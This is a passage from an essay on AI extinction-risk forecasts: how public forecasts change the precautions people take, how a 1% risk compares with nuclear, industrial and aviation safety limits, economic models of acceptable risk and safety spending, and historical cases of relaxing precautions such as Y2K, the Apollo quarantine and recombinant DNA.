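In an invented case, the risk is 10% with no precautions and 1% with every available precaution, so *r* = 0.10 − 0.09*m*, where *m* is the share of precautions taken. People take precautions in proportion to the forecast *F*, and take all of them once it reaches 5%, so *m* = *F*/0.05, up to a maximum of 1. If the forecaster announces 1%, people take only a fifth of the precautions, and the true risk is 0.10 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 8.2%. If the forecaster announces 10%, people take every precaution and the true risk is 1%. Both forecasts are far from the true risk because of how people respond to them.

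To find the forecast that fulfils itself, put the reaction into the formula for risk:

*F* = 0.10 − 0.09 × (*F*/0.05) = 0.10 − 1.8*F*.

This gives 2.8*F* = 0.10, so *F* is about 3.6%. People who read that forecast take about 71% of the precautions, which leaves a risk of 3.6%.

The forecaster might not find this number by trial and error. Suppose she announces 1%, discovers that the true risk is 8.2%, and corrects her forecast. People now take every precaution, and the risk falls to 1%. If she keeps correcting her forecast, it will alternate between the two figures for as long as people react the same way.

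In 1954, Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a correct election prediction if the prediction swayed voters. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separately asked the same about economic forecasts, such as a price forecast that changes how much producers supply. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions change without jumps as the forecast changes. For risk, a forecast of 0% can't be above the true risk, and a forecast of 100% can't be below it. If the true risk changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

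If a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in precautions, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once people react to it. Suppose a government takes every precaution when the forecast is 2% or more, which makes the risk 1%, and none when the forecast is lower, which makes the risk 10%. Any number the forecaster publishes will then be wrong.

A forecast higher than the self-consistent one can leave people safer. In the example, the self-consistent forecast leaves a risk of 3.6%, whereas announcing 5% would lower the risk to 1%. A forecaster who cared only about safety would therefore have a reason to exaggerate. But exaggerating would work only while people believed her, and they might stop once they noticed that her forecasts were always too high.

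One of the sceptics in the 2023 project, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, noticed the same feedback in his own estimate and called it the "warning paradox". His forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers' forecasts were high, since he expected worried people to work on the problem and make progress. Their forecasts, he added, might be high partly because people like him were not worried. He thought it was perhaps unwise to be more confident in the researchers' success than they were. If the researchers had all adopted his estimate and found other jobs, he would have lost one of his reasons for it.

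How much this matters for AI depends on how strongly governments and developers react to forecasts. If they don't react at all, *m* stays the same whatever the forecaster publishes, and the problem disappears.

### The Year 2000 computer problem

People reacted to warnings about the Year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers warned that computers might read 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent several years finding and repairing the affected systems, at a worldwide cost usually estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars. There were few serious failures when the date arrived.

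People still disagree about whether this shows that the repairs worked or that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries such as Italy and Russia had done far less than the United States or Britain and had come through about as well. He thought many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

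Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's Year 2000 work in Britain, says that the danger was real and that the repairs prevented serious failures. Countries that started late could use software that manufacturers had already corrected, and some depended less on computers. Some of the errors that got through were serious. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received test results that understated their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

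Both sides could be partly right, since repairing a bank's central systems may have been essential while checking every office computer was not. The quiet New Year alone can't settle the matter, because we would expect it whether the repairs worked or weren't needed. Quiggin's comparison between countries is the right kind of evidence, because some took more precautions than others, but the less careful countries benefited from other people's repairs, which weakens the comparison.

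Precautions against AI will be similarly hard to judge after the fact. If developers spend heavily on safety and no catastrophe follows, people will disagree about whether the spending worked or was wasted.

### What forecasters could publish instead

The simplest improvement would be to state the assumption with the number, for example "1%, if the developer completes all the planned tests". It would be better to publish two estimates, one with a particular policy and one without it, which would also avoid the feedback problem. In the worked example, a forecaster can announce "10% with no precautions and 1% with all of them" and be right whatever people do.

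A headline figure is often a weighted average of such a pair of estimates. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried forecaster puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of some event happening by 2030, and estimates the risk at 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. The average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If the event were the passage of a safety law, a legislator deciding how to vote would want to know the 6.2% and the 29.7%, and would have little use for the 25%.

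Some forecasters already make separate forecasts for different conditions. Wesley told Blake that he expected people to be fine if researchers solved two particular problems in AI safety, and that the odds were about even if they did not. LEAP also has separate slow and rapid scenarios, but they differ in how fast AI improves, not in what anyone does to make it safer.

However, even a pair of conditional estimates, one assuming that governments pause AI development and one assuming that they don't, may not show how much a pause would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Governments are more likely to order a pause when something has already gone wrong, so the estimated risk could be higher with a pause even if pausing reduces it. In the 2023 project, two of the nine sceptics who answered a question about a six-month pause said that a "yes" would make them more worried about extinction. They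 may have thought that a pause would do harm, but they may equally have taken it as a sign that the danger had grown. To ask about the effect of a pause, a forecaster has to specify that the world is the same in both cases until the decision, and participants have to imagine it that way.

Causal forecasts are also hard to check. A government either adopts a policy or doesn't, so forecasters can check only their estimate for the choice it made. Researchers could compare many similar decisions, or persuade officials to introduce a policy in randomly chosen places first. That is possible for a teacher-training programme, but hardly for a national law on advanced AI.

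AI forecasters could make paired estimates easier to get. A researcher can ask a model the same question under many different policies without its earlier answers influencing later ones, which isn't possible with a panel of superforecasters. There is much less evidence that these estimates would be accurate, because benchmarks mostly score models on whether they predicted what happened. A model can do well at that without being able to estimate what would have happened under another policy.

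Researchers have had more success testing whether a model's conditional estimates agree with its other estimates. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues asked models for the chance of one event, the chance of a second event if the first happened, and the chance of both. The product of the first two should equal the third. They found that models with more consistent answers also tended to forecast more accurately. But a model could pass all of these checks and still be wrong about cause and effect, for example by treating a pause in AI development as the cause of the danger that led to it.

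## Whether a one percent chance of human extinction is reassuring

A reader who knows what an estimate assumes still has to decide whether the number is large. One percent is a useful test case because it lies between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which are 0.38% and 3%.

### Expected deaths and yearly risk

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A 1% chance that all of them die comes to

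0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million expected deaths,

which is close to the higher estimates of the death toll of the Second World War. At 0.38% the figure is about 32 million. Nobody would ever count 83 million bodies, because the number is an average over 99 cases in which AI kills no one and one case in which it kills everyone. The sum also uses today's population as a stand-in for whoever is alive when the extinction happens, and it leaves out all the people who would have been born later.

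If a 1% chance of extinction is spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, the yearly chance *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)⁷⁴ = 0.99, so *p* is about 1.4 in 10,000. For a 0.38% chance, the yearly chance is about 0.5 in 10,000. Roughly 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, a figure Shulman and Thornley use for a similar comparison in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* That is 1.2 in 10,000, so a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 adds about as much to an American's yearly chance of dying as traffic does.

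Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, about 1/400 of what an even spread of their 0.38% would give. They evidently expected nearly all of the risk to come after 2030, so the yearly chance in some decades would be well above the average.

### Limits for reactors, factories and aircraft

Regulators have had to decide how much risk to tolerate from other technologies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for nuclear plants in 1986. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the chance that someone living within a mile of a plant dies suddenly in an accident, and a plant should add no more than 0.1% to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. Accidents of all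 types killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the first goal limits the added risk of death to about 1 in 2 million a year.

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out limits on the risk of death for members of the public living near an industrial hazard. It regards a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

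| Risk or standard | One person's chance of dying, per year |
|---|---|
| Extinction, if the chance is 1% by 2100 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| American road deaths | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extinction, if the chance is 0.38% by 2100 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 0.01 in 10,000 |
| NRC goal for sudden death near a reactor | 0.005 in 10,000 |

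By the British standard, a 1% chance of extinction would be intolerable, and a 0.38% chance would be tolerable only if developers had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

The comparison is imperfect, mainly because these limits protect individuals near a single site. Under them, a person's death counts the same whether or not everyone else dies too. The British regulator separately limits the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people to 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 would be within that limit, although extinction would kill more than 100 million times as many people. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents with many deaths, but the NRC left this out of the goals it adopted in 1986. Under a third NRC guideline, a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's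 operation, which is about 1 in 10,000 a year for the roughly 95 American reactors together. The NRC therefore wants a large release anywhere in the country to be slightly less likely than human extinction would be at 1% by 2100.

In other ways the comparison is unfair to AI. Reactor engineers can base many of their estimates on the failure records of pumps and valves, whereas the 1% figure is a judgement. The NRC also uses its numbers as goals for judging its regulations, and a plant does not lose its licence for missing one.

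Aviation limits are set per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that designers aim for fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours from failures of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen at most once in a billion hours. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1.6 in 100 million per hour, which is lower than the target for the whole aircraft. But a passenger who flies 20 hours a year faces a yearly risk of at most 2 in a million from such failures, while everyone faces the extinction risk every hour of the year, so the yearly extinction risk is about 70 times larger.

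### How much risk faster growth is worth

AI may also bring much larger benefits than a power station. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year.

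If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%, so people should go ahead. At 2% a year, the expected loss is 12%, and they should stop at once. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how sharply the answer can change.

As people get richer, they value an extra year of life more relative to extra consumption, so at some point the risk of extinction outweighs the gain from using AI. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows. With an extinction risk of 1% a year and γ at 1, people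 should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk at the start. If it survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, both for faster growth alone and when medical advances also halve the death rate.

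| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make so much difference because they aren't subject to the limit on how much money can improve people's lives. Even infinite wealth would raise the 1.9% only to 2.6%.

These limits are all above 1%, but someone who believes the 1% figure would be wrong to cite them as a reason to go ahead, because the two risks are not comparable. Jones's limits assume that AI will transform the economy if it does not kill everyone, whereas a forecast for 2100 includes the chance that AI never becomes that powerful. A reader of Hanania's post on AI doom pointed out that much of the chance of survival comes from worlds where AI never becomes superhuman, and those worlds don't get the benefits either. If there is a 20% chance of transformative AI, and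 only such an AI could cause extinction, then an overall risk of 1% means a 5% risk once transformative AI arrives. That is above Jones's limits in the growth-only case for a γ of 2 or 3.

Jones also compares using AI now with never using it, but he acknowledges that waiting until safety research has lowered the risk may be better. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that adds pauses to his model, now has a correction stating that a pause of some length is best under some assumptions.

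In his analysis, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because more is at stake. If it also halves the death rate, future people would live longer too, and in one of his examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the same economist takes the arrival of AI as given. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

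How much of that sum to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% chance of human extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

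The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk falls quickly as the risk falls, from 8.3% at a risk of 0.5% to zero at 0.1%. Solving Jones's equation shows that spending stops being worthwhile when the risk is below about 0.24%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations and was zero in a third of them.

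Spread evenly, a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.14% per decade, and a 0.38% chance is about 0.05%. Both are below the 0.24% threshold, so on the main assumptions of Jones's model, society should spend nothing on reducing the risk in the first decade. The conclusion that a 1% risk justifies enormous spending depends on the risk arriving soon.

It also depends on precautions being expensive. Jones assumes that 1% of a year's GDP, nearly $300 billion, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that money goes much further. They propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value this as follows:

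1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. If Americans die at the same rate, a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

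The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation leaves out people in other countries and gives future generations no special weight. With a more typical value of life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The weakest step is the estimate that the measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. In Jones's main case, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. Neither figure comes from measuring what safety spending achieves.

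Still, spending on AI safety can be justified without the full 0.1-point reduction in risk. Most of the $400 billion would go on pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that part pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the risk from AI is 0.05% per decade, that is a cut of about 3%. Someone who finds 0.38% reassuring could therefore still support the spending if she thinks it would reduce the risk by that much.

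### Whether tiny probabilities can justify anything

Multiplying a small chance by a vast loss can lead to absurd conclusions. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger offers Pascal a huge reward tomorrow for his wallet today. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but unless he rules out honesty entirely, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. The same reasoning applies to extinction if it would prevent trillions of future lives. Even a one-in-a-trillion risk could then justify ruinous sacrifices, and people could demand such sacrifices just by describing a new way the world might end.

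Shulman and Thornley accept that this is a problem for arguments that rest on the value of future generations. A government that followed such arguments might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents never meet anyone from outside, and voters would not accept that.

Their solution is to count mainly the lives of people alive today, at the value those people put on small reductions in risk. This limits the possible loss. At $10 million a life, removing a one-in-a-trillion chance that all 330 million Americans die is worth about $3,300 to the whole country. Removing a 1% chance is worth $33 trillion. Under this rule, people can dismiss the mugger's threat and still justify spending heavily to reduce a 1% risk.

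Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he thought was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next 24 hours, a risk such a man does not worry about. Both 1% and 0.38% are far above this threshold. But the yearly risk implied by the 0.38% figure is below it, and so is the daily risk from almost any danger, so a person could dismiss nearly every danger by dividing it into short enough periods.

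The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory that stops tiny chances of enormous gains from dominating decisions has unwelcome consequences. It must either sometimes turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This is a serious puzzle for ethics, but it concerns probabilities much smaller than 1%, and people buy insurance against fires that are about 1% likely.

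### Sums built on guesses

The complaint that the probabilities in these calculations are guesses is harder to answer. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two long-standing supporters of new technology, warns against "seemingly precise and empirical claims" about catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion looks precise, but it depends on the cut of 0.1 points, which is a judgement. Their estimate of the initial risk is no firmer. For AI, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which he got by multiplying his judgements of the chance of human-level AI (50%) and the chance of disaster if it comes (20%).

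Nuclear regulators faced a milder form of this problem. The NRC's advisers warned that analysts were fundamentally unable to calculate risk precisely, because data were patchy and analyses always missed something. They still thought staff would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the numbers than without them. The commission used the estimates to judge its rules but refused to make them licensing requirements, and it kept requiring several independent layers of protection in case the estimates were wrong. AI forecasters have much less data than reactor engineers, so there is even more reason to treat their numbers this way.

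Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. For example, a minister using the break-even figure of 1 in 65,000 does not have to know the true risk. She only has to judge whether $10 billion of safety work would lower it by at least that much. Nobody has measured that reduction either, but people who disagree widely about the total risk may agree on whether it is large enough.

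Some precautions can also be justified without speculative numbers. Shulman and Thornley value their pandemic measures separately, using the observed rate of about one pandemic as bad as COVID-19 per century and an estimated cost of $16 trillion to the United States. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. The Breakthrough Journal essay similarly rejects extinction as the standard for AI safety and calls for more attention to how people might misuse AI, for instance to build weapons. For someone who agrees, the 0.38% figure gives little reason to either relax or tighten precautions.

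### The lives that delay could cost

Precautions may also lead to deaths by delaying advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, as in Jones's more hopeful case, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths. Removing a 0.38% chance of extinction saves 32 million lives on average, so a delay of little more than a year would cancel the benefit. Removing a 1% chance would justify a delay of less than three years. On this argument, a low estimate is a reason to hurry, and excessive caution harms the sick and the old.

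The calculation depends on AI halving the death rate as soon as it arrives, but new medicines need trials, factories and doctors, and don't reach everyone at once. It also counts all deaths equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill every child as well. Delay would therefore look less harmful relative to extinction if we counted years of life lost, unless AI would give old people many more decades. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whom many people care about to some degree. And the argument doesn't apply to precautions that cause no delay, such as safety research done alongside development.

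Delay does not always make AI safer, either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer that learns more about safety as time passes. If it slows down, it knows more by the time it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends more months with dangerous systems in use. If the developer learns nothing in the extra months, slowing down can increase the risk. Someone who wants a delay therefore has to explain what people would learn from it.

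### Why 1% can feel like zero

A person might accept this arithmetic and still not feel that 1% is worth worrying about. In laboratory experiments published in 1993, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey tested how people respond to small risks. Participants bid real money for insurance against a loss of known size and probability. When the loss was fairly likely, most bids were close to its expected cost. When its probability was 1%, the bids split into two groups, with many people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than the expected cost.

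Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had similarly suggested in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. If the public responds to AI forecasts in the same way, a published forecast of 1% will completely reassure some readers and frighten others, and few will have the average reaction. But participants in the insurance experiments stood to lose only modest sums, and people may think differently about human extinction.

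Ignoring small risks can be sensible, since nobody has time to guard against all of them, but whether a risk seems small depends on the period it covers. In 1978 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of seat belts, which few Americans wore at the time. They told some people that the chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 3.5 million per car trip, and others that it was about 1% over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips. Only 10% of the first group said that they expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% of the second. The lifetime figures also increased support for a seat belt law from 54% to 78%. The answers about wearing seat belts were stated intentions, which people often fail to carry out.

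The seat-belt figures happen to be very close to those for AI. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1 in 2.7 million per day. A minister who hears the daily figure could easily conclude, every day until 2100, that the matter can wait until tomorrow.

Opinion surveys suggest that many people want more assurance than a low estimate gives. In a 2025 poll of American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Taken literally, a demand for proof rules out a risk of 1%, or even 0.38%. But the question included neither a probability nor the benefits people would give up by waiting, so the poll does not measure how much risk they would accept in return for a cure for cancer.

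## When a lower estimate justifies fewer precautions

Precautions cost money and time, so it would be wasteful to keep all of them after learning that a danger is small. Economists have a standard rule for how much precaution to take. Let *c*(*m*) be the cost of taking precautions *m*, and *L* the loss if the harm happens. The expected loss is the remaining risk times *L*, and people should choose the *m* that makes the total

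*c*(*m*) + *r*(*m*)*L*

as small as possible. In practice they should keep adding precautions until the last one costs as much as the expected loss it prevents. The rule is the same whatever value people put on *L*, though that value is hard to settle when the loss is human extinction.

In the earlier invented example, the developer's system has a 5% chance of a serious accident with no safety tests, 2.5% with half of them and 1% with all of them. If an accident would cost $1 billion, the first half of the tests reduces the expected loss by $25 million, and the second half reduces it by another $15 million. The developer should run all the tests if each half costs $10 million, but only the first half if each costs $20 million, even though a 2.5% risk remains.

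Now suppose new evidence shows that an accident is ten times less likely at every level of testing. The two halves of the tests would then prevent losses of only $2.5 million and $1.5 million. At $10 million each, neither is worth running, so the lower estimate justifies dropping both. But the developer should still run both if each costs $1 million, even though the risk without any tests would be only 0.5%. A high risk does not justify a precaution by itself either. Even a cheap inspection of another system with a 20% chance of an accident would be a waste if it could neither change that chance nor teach anyone anything.

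A risk estimate can also fall for a reason that makes a precaution more valuable. Suppose engineers discover that the second half of the tests catches more faults than they thought, so the risk with full testing is 0.5% rather than 1%. The published estimate halves, but the second half of the tests turns out to prevent $20 million of expected loss rather than $15 million, so managers have less reason to cut those tests than before.

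### How far one study should move a belief

A reassuring result should lower a risk estimate more when that result would have been less likely if the danger were real. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system has a dangerous flaw. Her test finds the flaw 60% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would have the flaw, and 40 of those would pass the test, along with 855 of the 900 sound ones. If her system passes, the chance that it has the flaw is therefore 40 in 895, or about 4.5%. If the test found the flaw 99% of the time, the chance would drop to about 0.1%. If every system passed the test, the chance would stay at 10%.

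A test can reassure her only if it could also alarm her. If her system fails, the chance of a flaw rises to about 57%. Weighted by how likely each result is, that figure and the lower one for a pass average 10%, which was her estimate before the test. If she knows in advance that the test will reassure her, she learns nothing from it.

Studies can also be wrong. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

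P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 0.01% and is 95% likely to be sound, but the risk would be 5% if it is not. The total is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.26%,

which is 26 times the published figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. The 5% is the hardest number to defend. A reader learns nothing from a flawed analysis, so a natural choice is whatever she believed before she read it.

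The correction matters most when the published figure is tiny. On the same assumptions, it would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% only to about 0.6%. But they reached their figure by judgement rather than calculation, so a reader may well give it less than a 95% chance of being sound.

Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. They also describe a mistake in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error,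 the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is far larger than the risk it was supposed to measure.

The physicists had relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same type had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this argument. No one would be alive to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they still found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which supported the physicists' conclusion.

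Ord and colleagues argue that people can still be reassured, even though any argument could be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If another analysis, based on a different method, also gave a risk of 0.01% and was 95% likely to be sound, the chance that both were flawed would be only 0.25%, provided they were independent. The total risk in the example would then fall from 0.26% to about 0.02%.

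### When to wait for more information

Someone who has updated an estimate correctly may still do better to wait before acting on it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A builder can wait a year, but nobody can restore a wilderness once it is gone. If people are likely to learn more about the land's value, they have an extra reason to preserve it for now, even if they don't mind taking risks. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

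In an invented case, a government has a safety rule that costs $100 million a year and has two years left to run. There is a 10% chance that dropping the rule, now or next year, would cause $1.5 billion of damage that nobody could undo. A study due in a year will show for certain whether it would. The government has three options:

- If it keeps the rule for both years, it saves nothing and loses nothing.
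- If it drops the rule now, it saves $200 million and has an expected loss of $150 million, for a net gain of $50 million.
- If it waits for the study and then drops the rule only if that is safe, it has a 90% chance of saving $100 million, which is worth $90 million.

An official who compared only the first two options would drop the rule at once, but waiting is worth $40 million more.

That advantage depends on people learning something from the study. If the study never came, the government would do better to drop the rule now. The advantage also depends on the damage being irreversible. If officials could restore the rule in time to prevent any harm, they could safely drop it now and see what happened.

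Waiting also costs money. If the rule cost $200 million a year, dropping it now would be worth $250 million and waiting only $180 million. In this example, dropping the rule now is better than waiting if the rule costs more than about $136 million a year. The OECD notes that the costs of a precaution can also be irreversible. For example, a university that builds a high-security laboratory to comply with a rule can't get its money back when the rule lapses.

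### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In February 2025, astronomers cut their estimate of an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth by a factor of nearly 800 in less than a week. In January they had put the chance that the asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit on 22 December 2032 at just over 1%. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage the area around the impact. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest that NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Observations from the following night brought the chance down to 1.5%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). On 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network, a worldwide group of observers, announced in its *Final Notification* (2025) that the chance was 0.004%.

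The new evidence was a series of measurements of the asteroid's position. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains that the estimate rose at first because a growing share of the asteroid's possible orbits led to an impact. Further measurements then ruled out nearly all of those orbits. Three centres calculated the final figure, which protects against a mistake by one of them, but errors in their shared observations could have made all three wrong.

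The earlier estimate of 3.1% was sound. At that point, it had about a 97% chance of eventually falling to zero and about a 3% chance of rising to 100%. The greater chance of a fall did not by itself justify relaxing in advance. Waiting for better measurements made sense because they would arrive within weeks and any impact was nearly eight years away.

### Quarantine after the Moon landings

When the first astronauts returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA quarantined them in case they had brought back dangerous microbes. Scientists exposed many species to lunar material. According to NASA's history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, no exotic microorganisms appeared in their cultures, although the material stimulated growth in some plants. A committee of federal agencies concluded that the samples were biologically harmless and released them that September.

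After Apollo 12 had also returned safely, the committee recommended ending the quarantine of crews but continuing to test and contain the samples. The Space Science Board, which advised NASA, agreed in general but wanted to keep the quarantine for Apollo 13, because that crew was going to the highlands, where conditions might differ from those on the dark plains where the first two crews had landed. Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon. NASA then kept the quarantine for Apollo 14, because its crew planned to collect a deep core sample that might differ from surface material. NASA ended the crew quarantine in April 1971, after tests on the Apollo 14 samples had also found no life. NASA's *Biomedical Results of Apollo* reports that staff continued some biological tests on the Apollo 15 samples, but only a third as many as before.

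The officials relaxed precautions only as far as their evidence supported, but the quarantine was less secure than they had claimed. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023) contrasts the quarantine's limits with NASA's assurances to policymakers and the public that nothing could get out. During tests on the Apollo 11 samples, a torn glove and a leaking steriliser exposed six technicians to lunar material. The glove accident sent two of them into quarantine, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. If there had been dangerous microbes on the Moon, the quarantine might not have contained them.

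The quarantine leaked, so under the cost-and-loss rule it was worth less from the beginning than a secure one would have been. But the leaks do not undermine the decision to end it. The main evidence was that scientists had looked for life in the lunar material and found none, not that everyone had stayed healthy during the quarantine.

### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists relaxed their own precautions on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg was planning an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues worried that its genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974 Berg and others called for a pause in some experiments, although they had no evidence of harm. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of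 the work in secure laboratories.

They also agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, so precautions were supposed to loosen if the estimate fell. Loosening them took nearly four years, recalls Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson was then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which wrote the rules. In January 1979, the NIH greatly eased them for experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. A National Library of Medicine note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes this to a growing realisation that K-12 did not pose the dangers scientists had feared.

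Berg and others set out the evidence in the 1978 *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation*, which the microbiologist Daniel Nathans edited. Researchers had carried out more than 250 studies without any sign of harm. Almost all specialists in infectious disease agreed that K-12 could not establish itself in a normal intestine, and that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not make it dangerous. Where researchers had checked, ordinary bacteria tended to outcompete those with added DNA.

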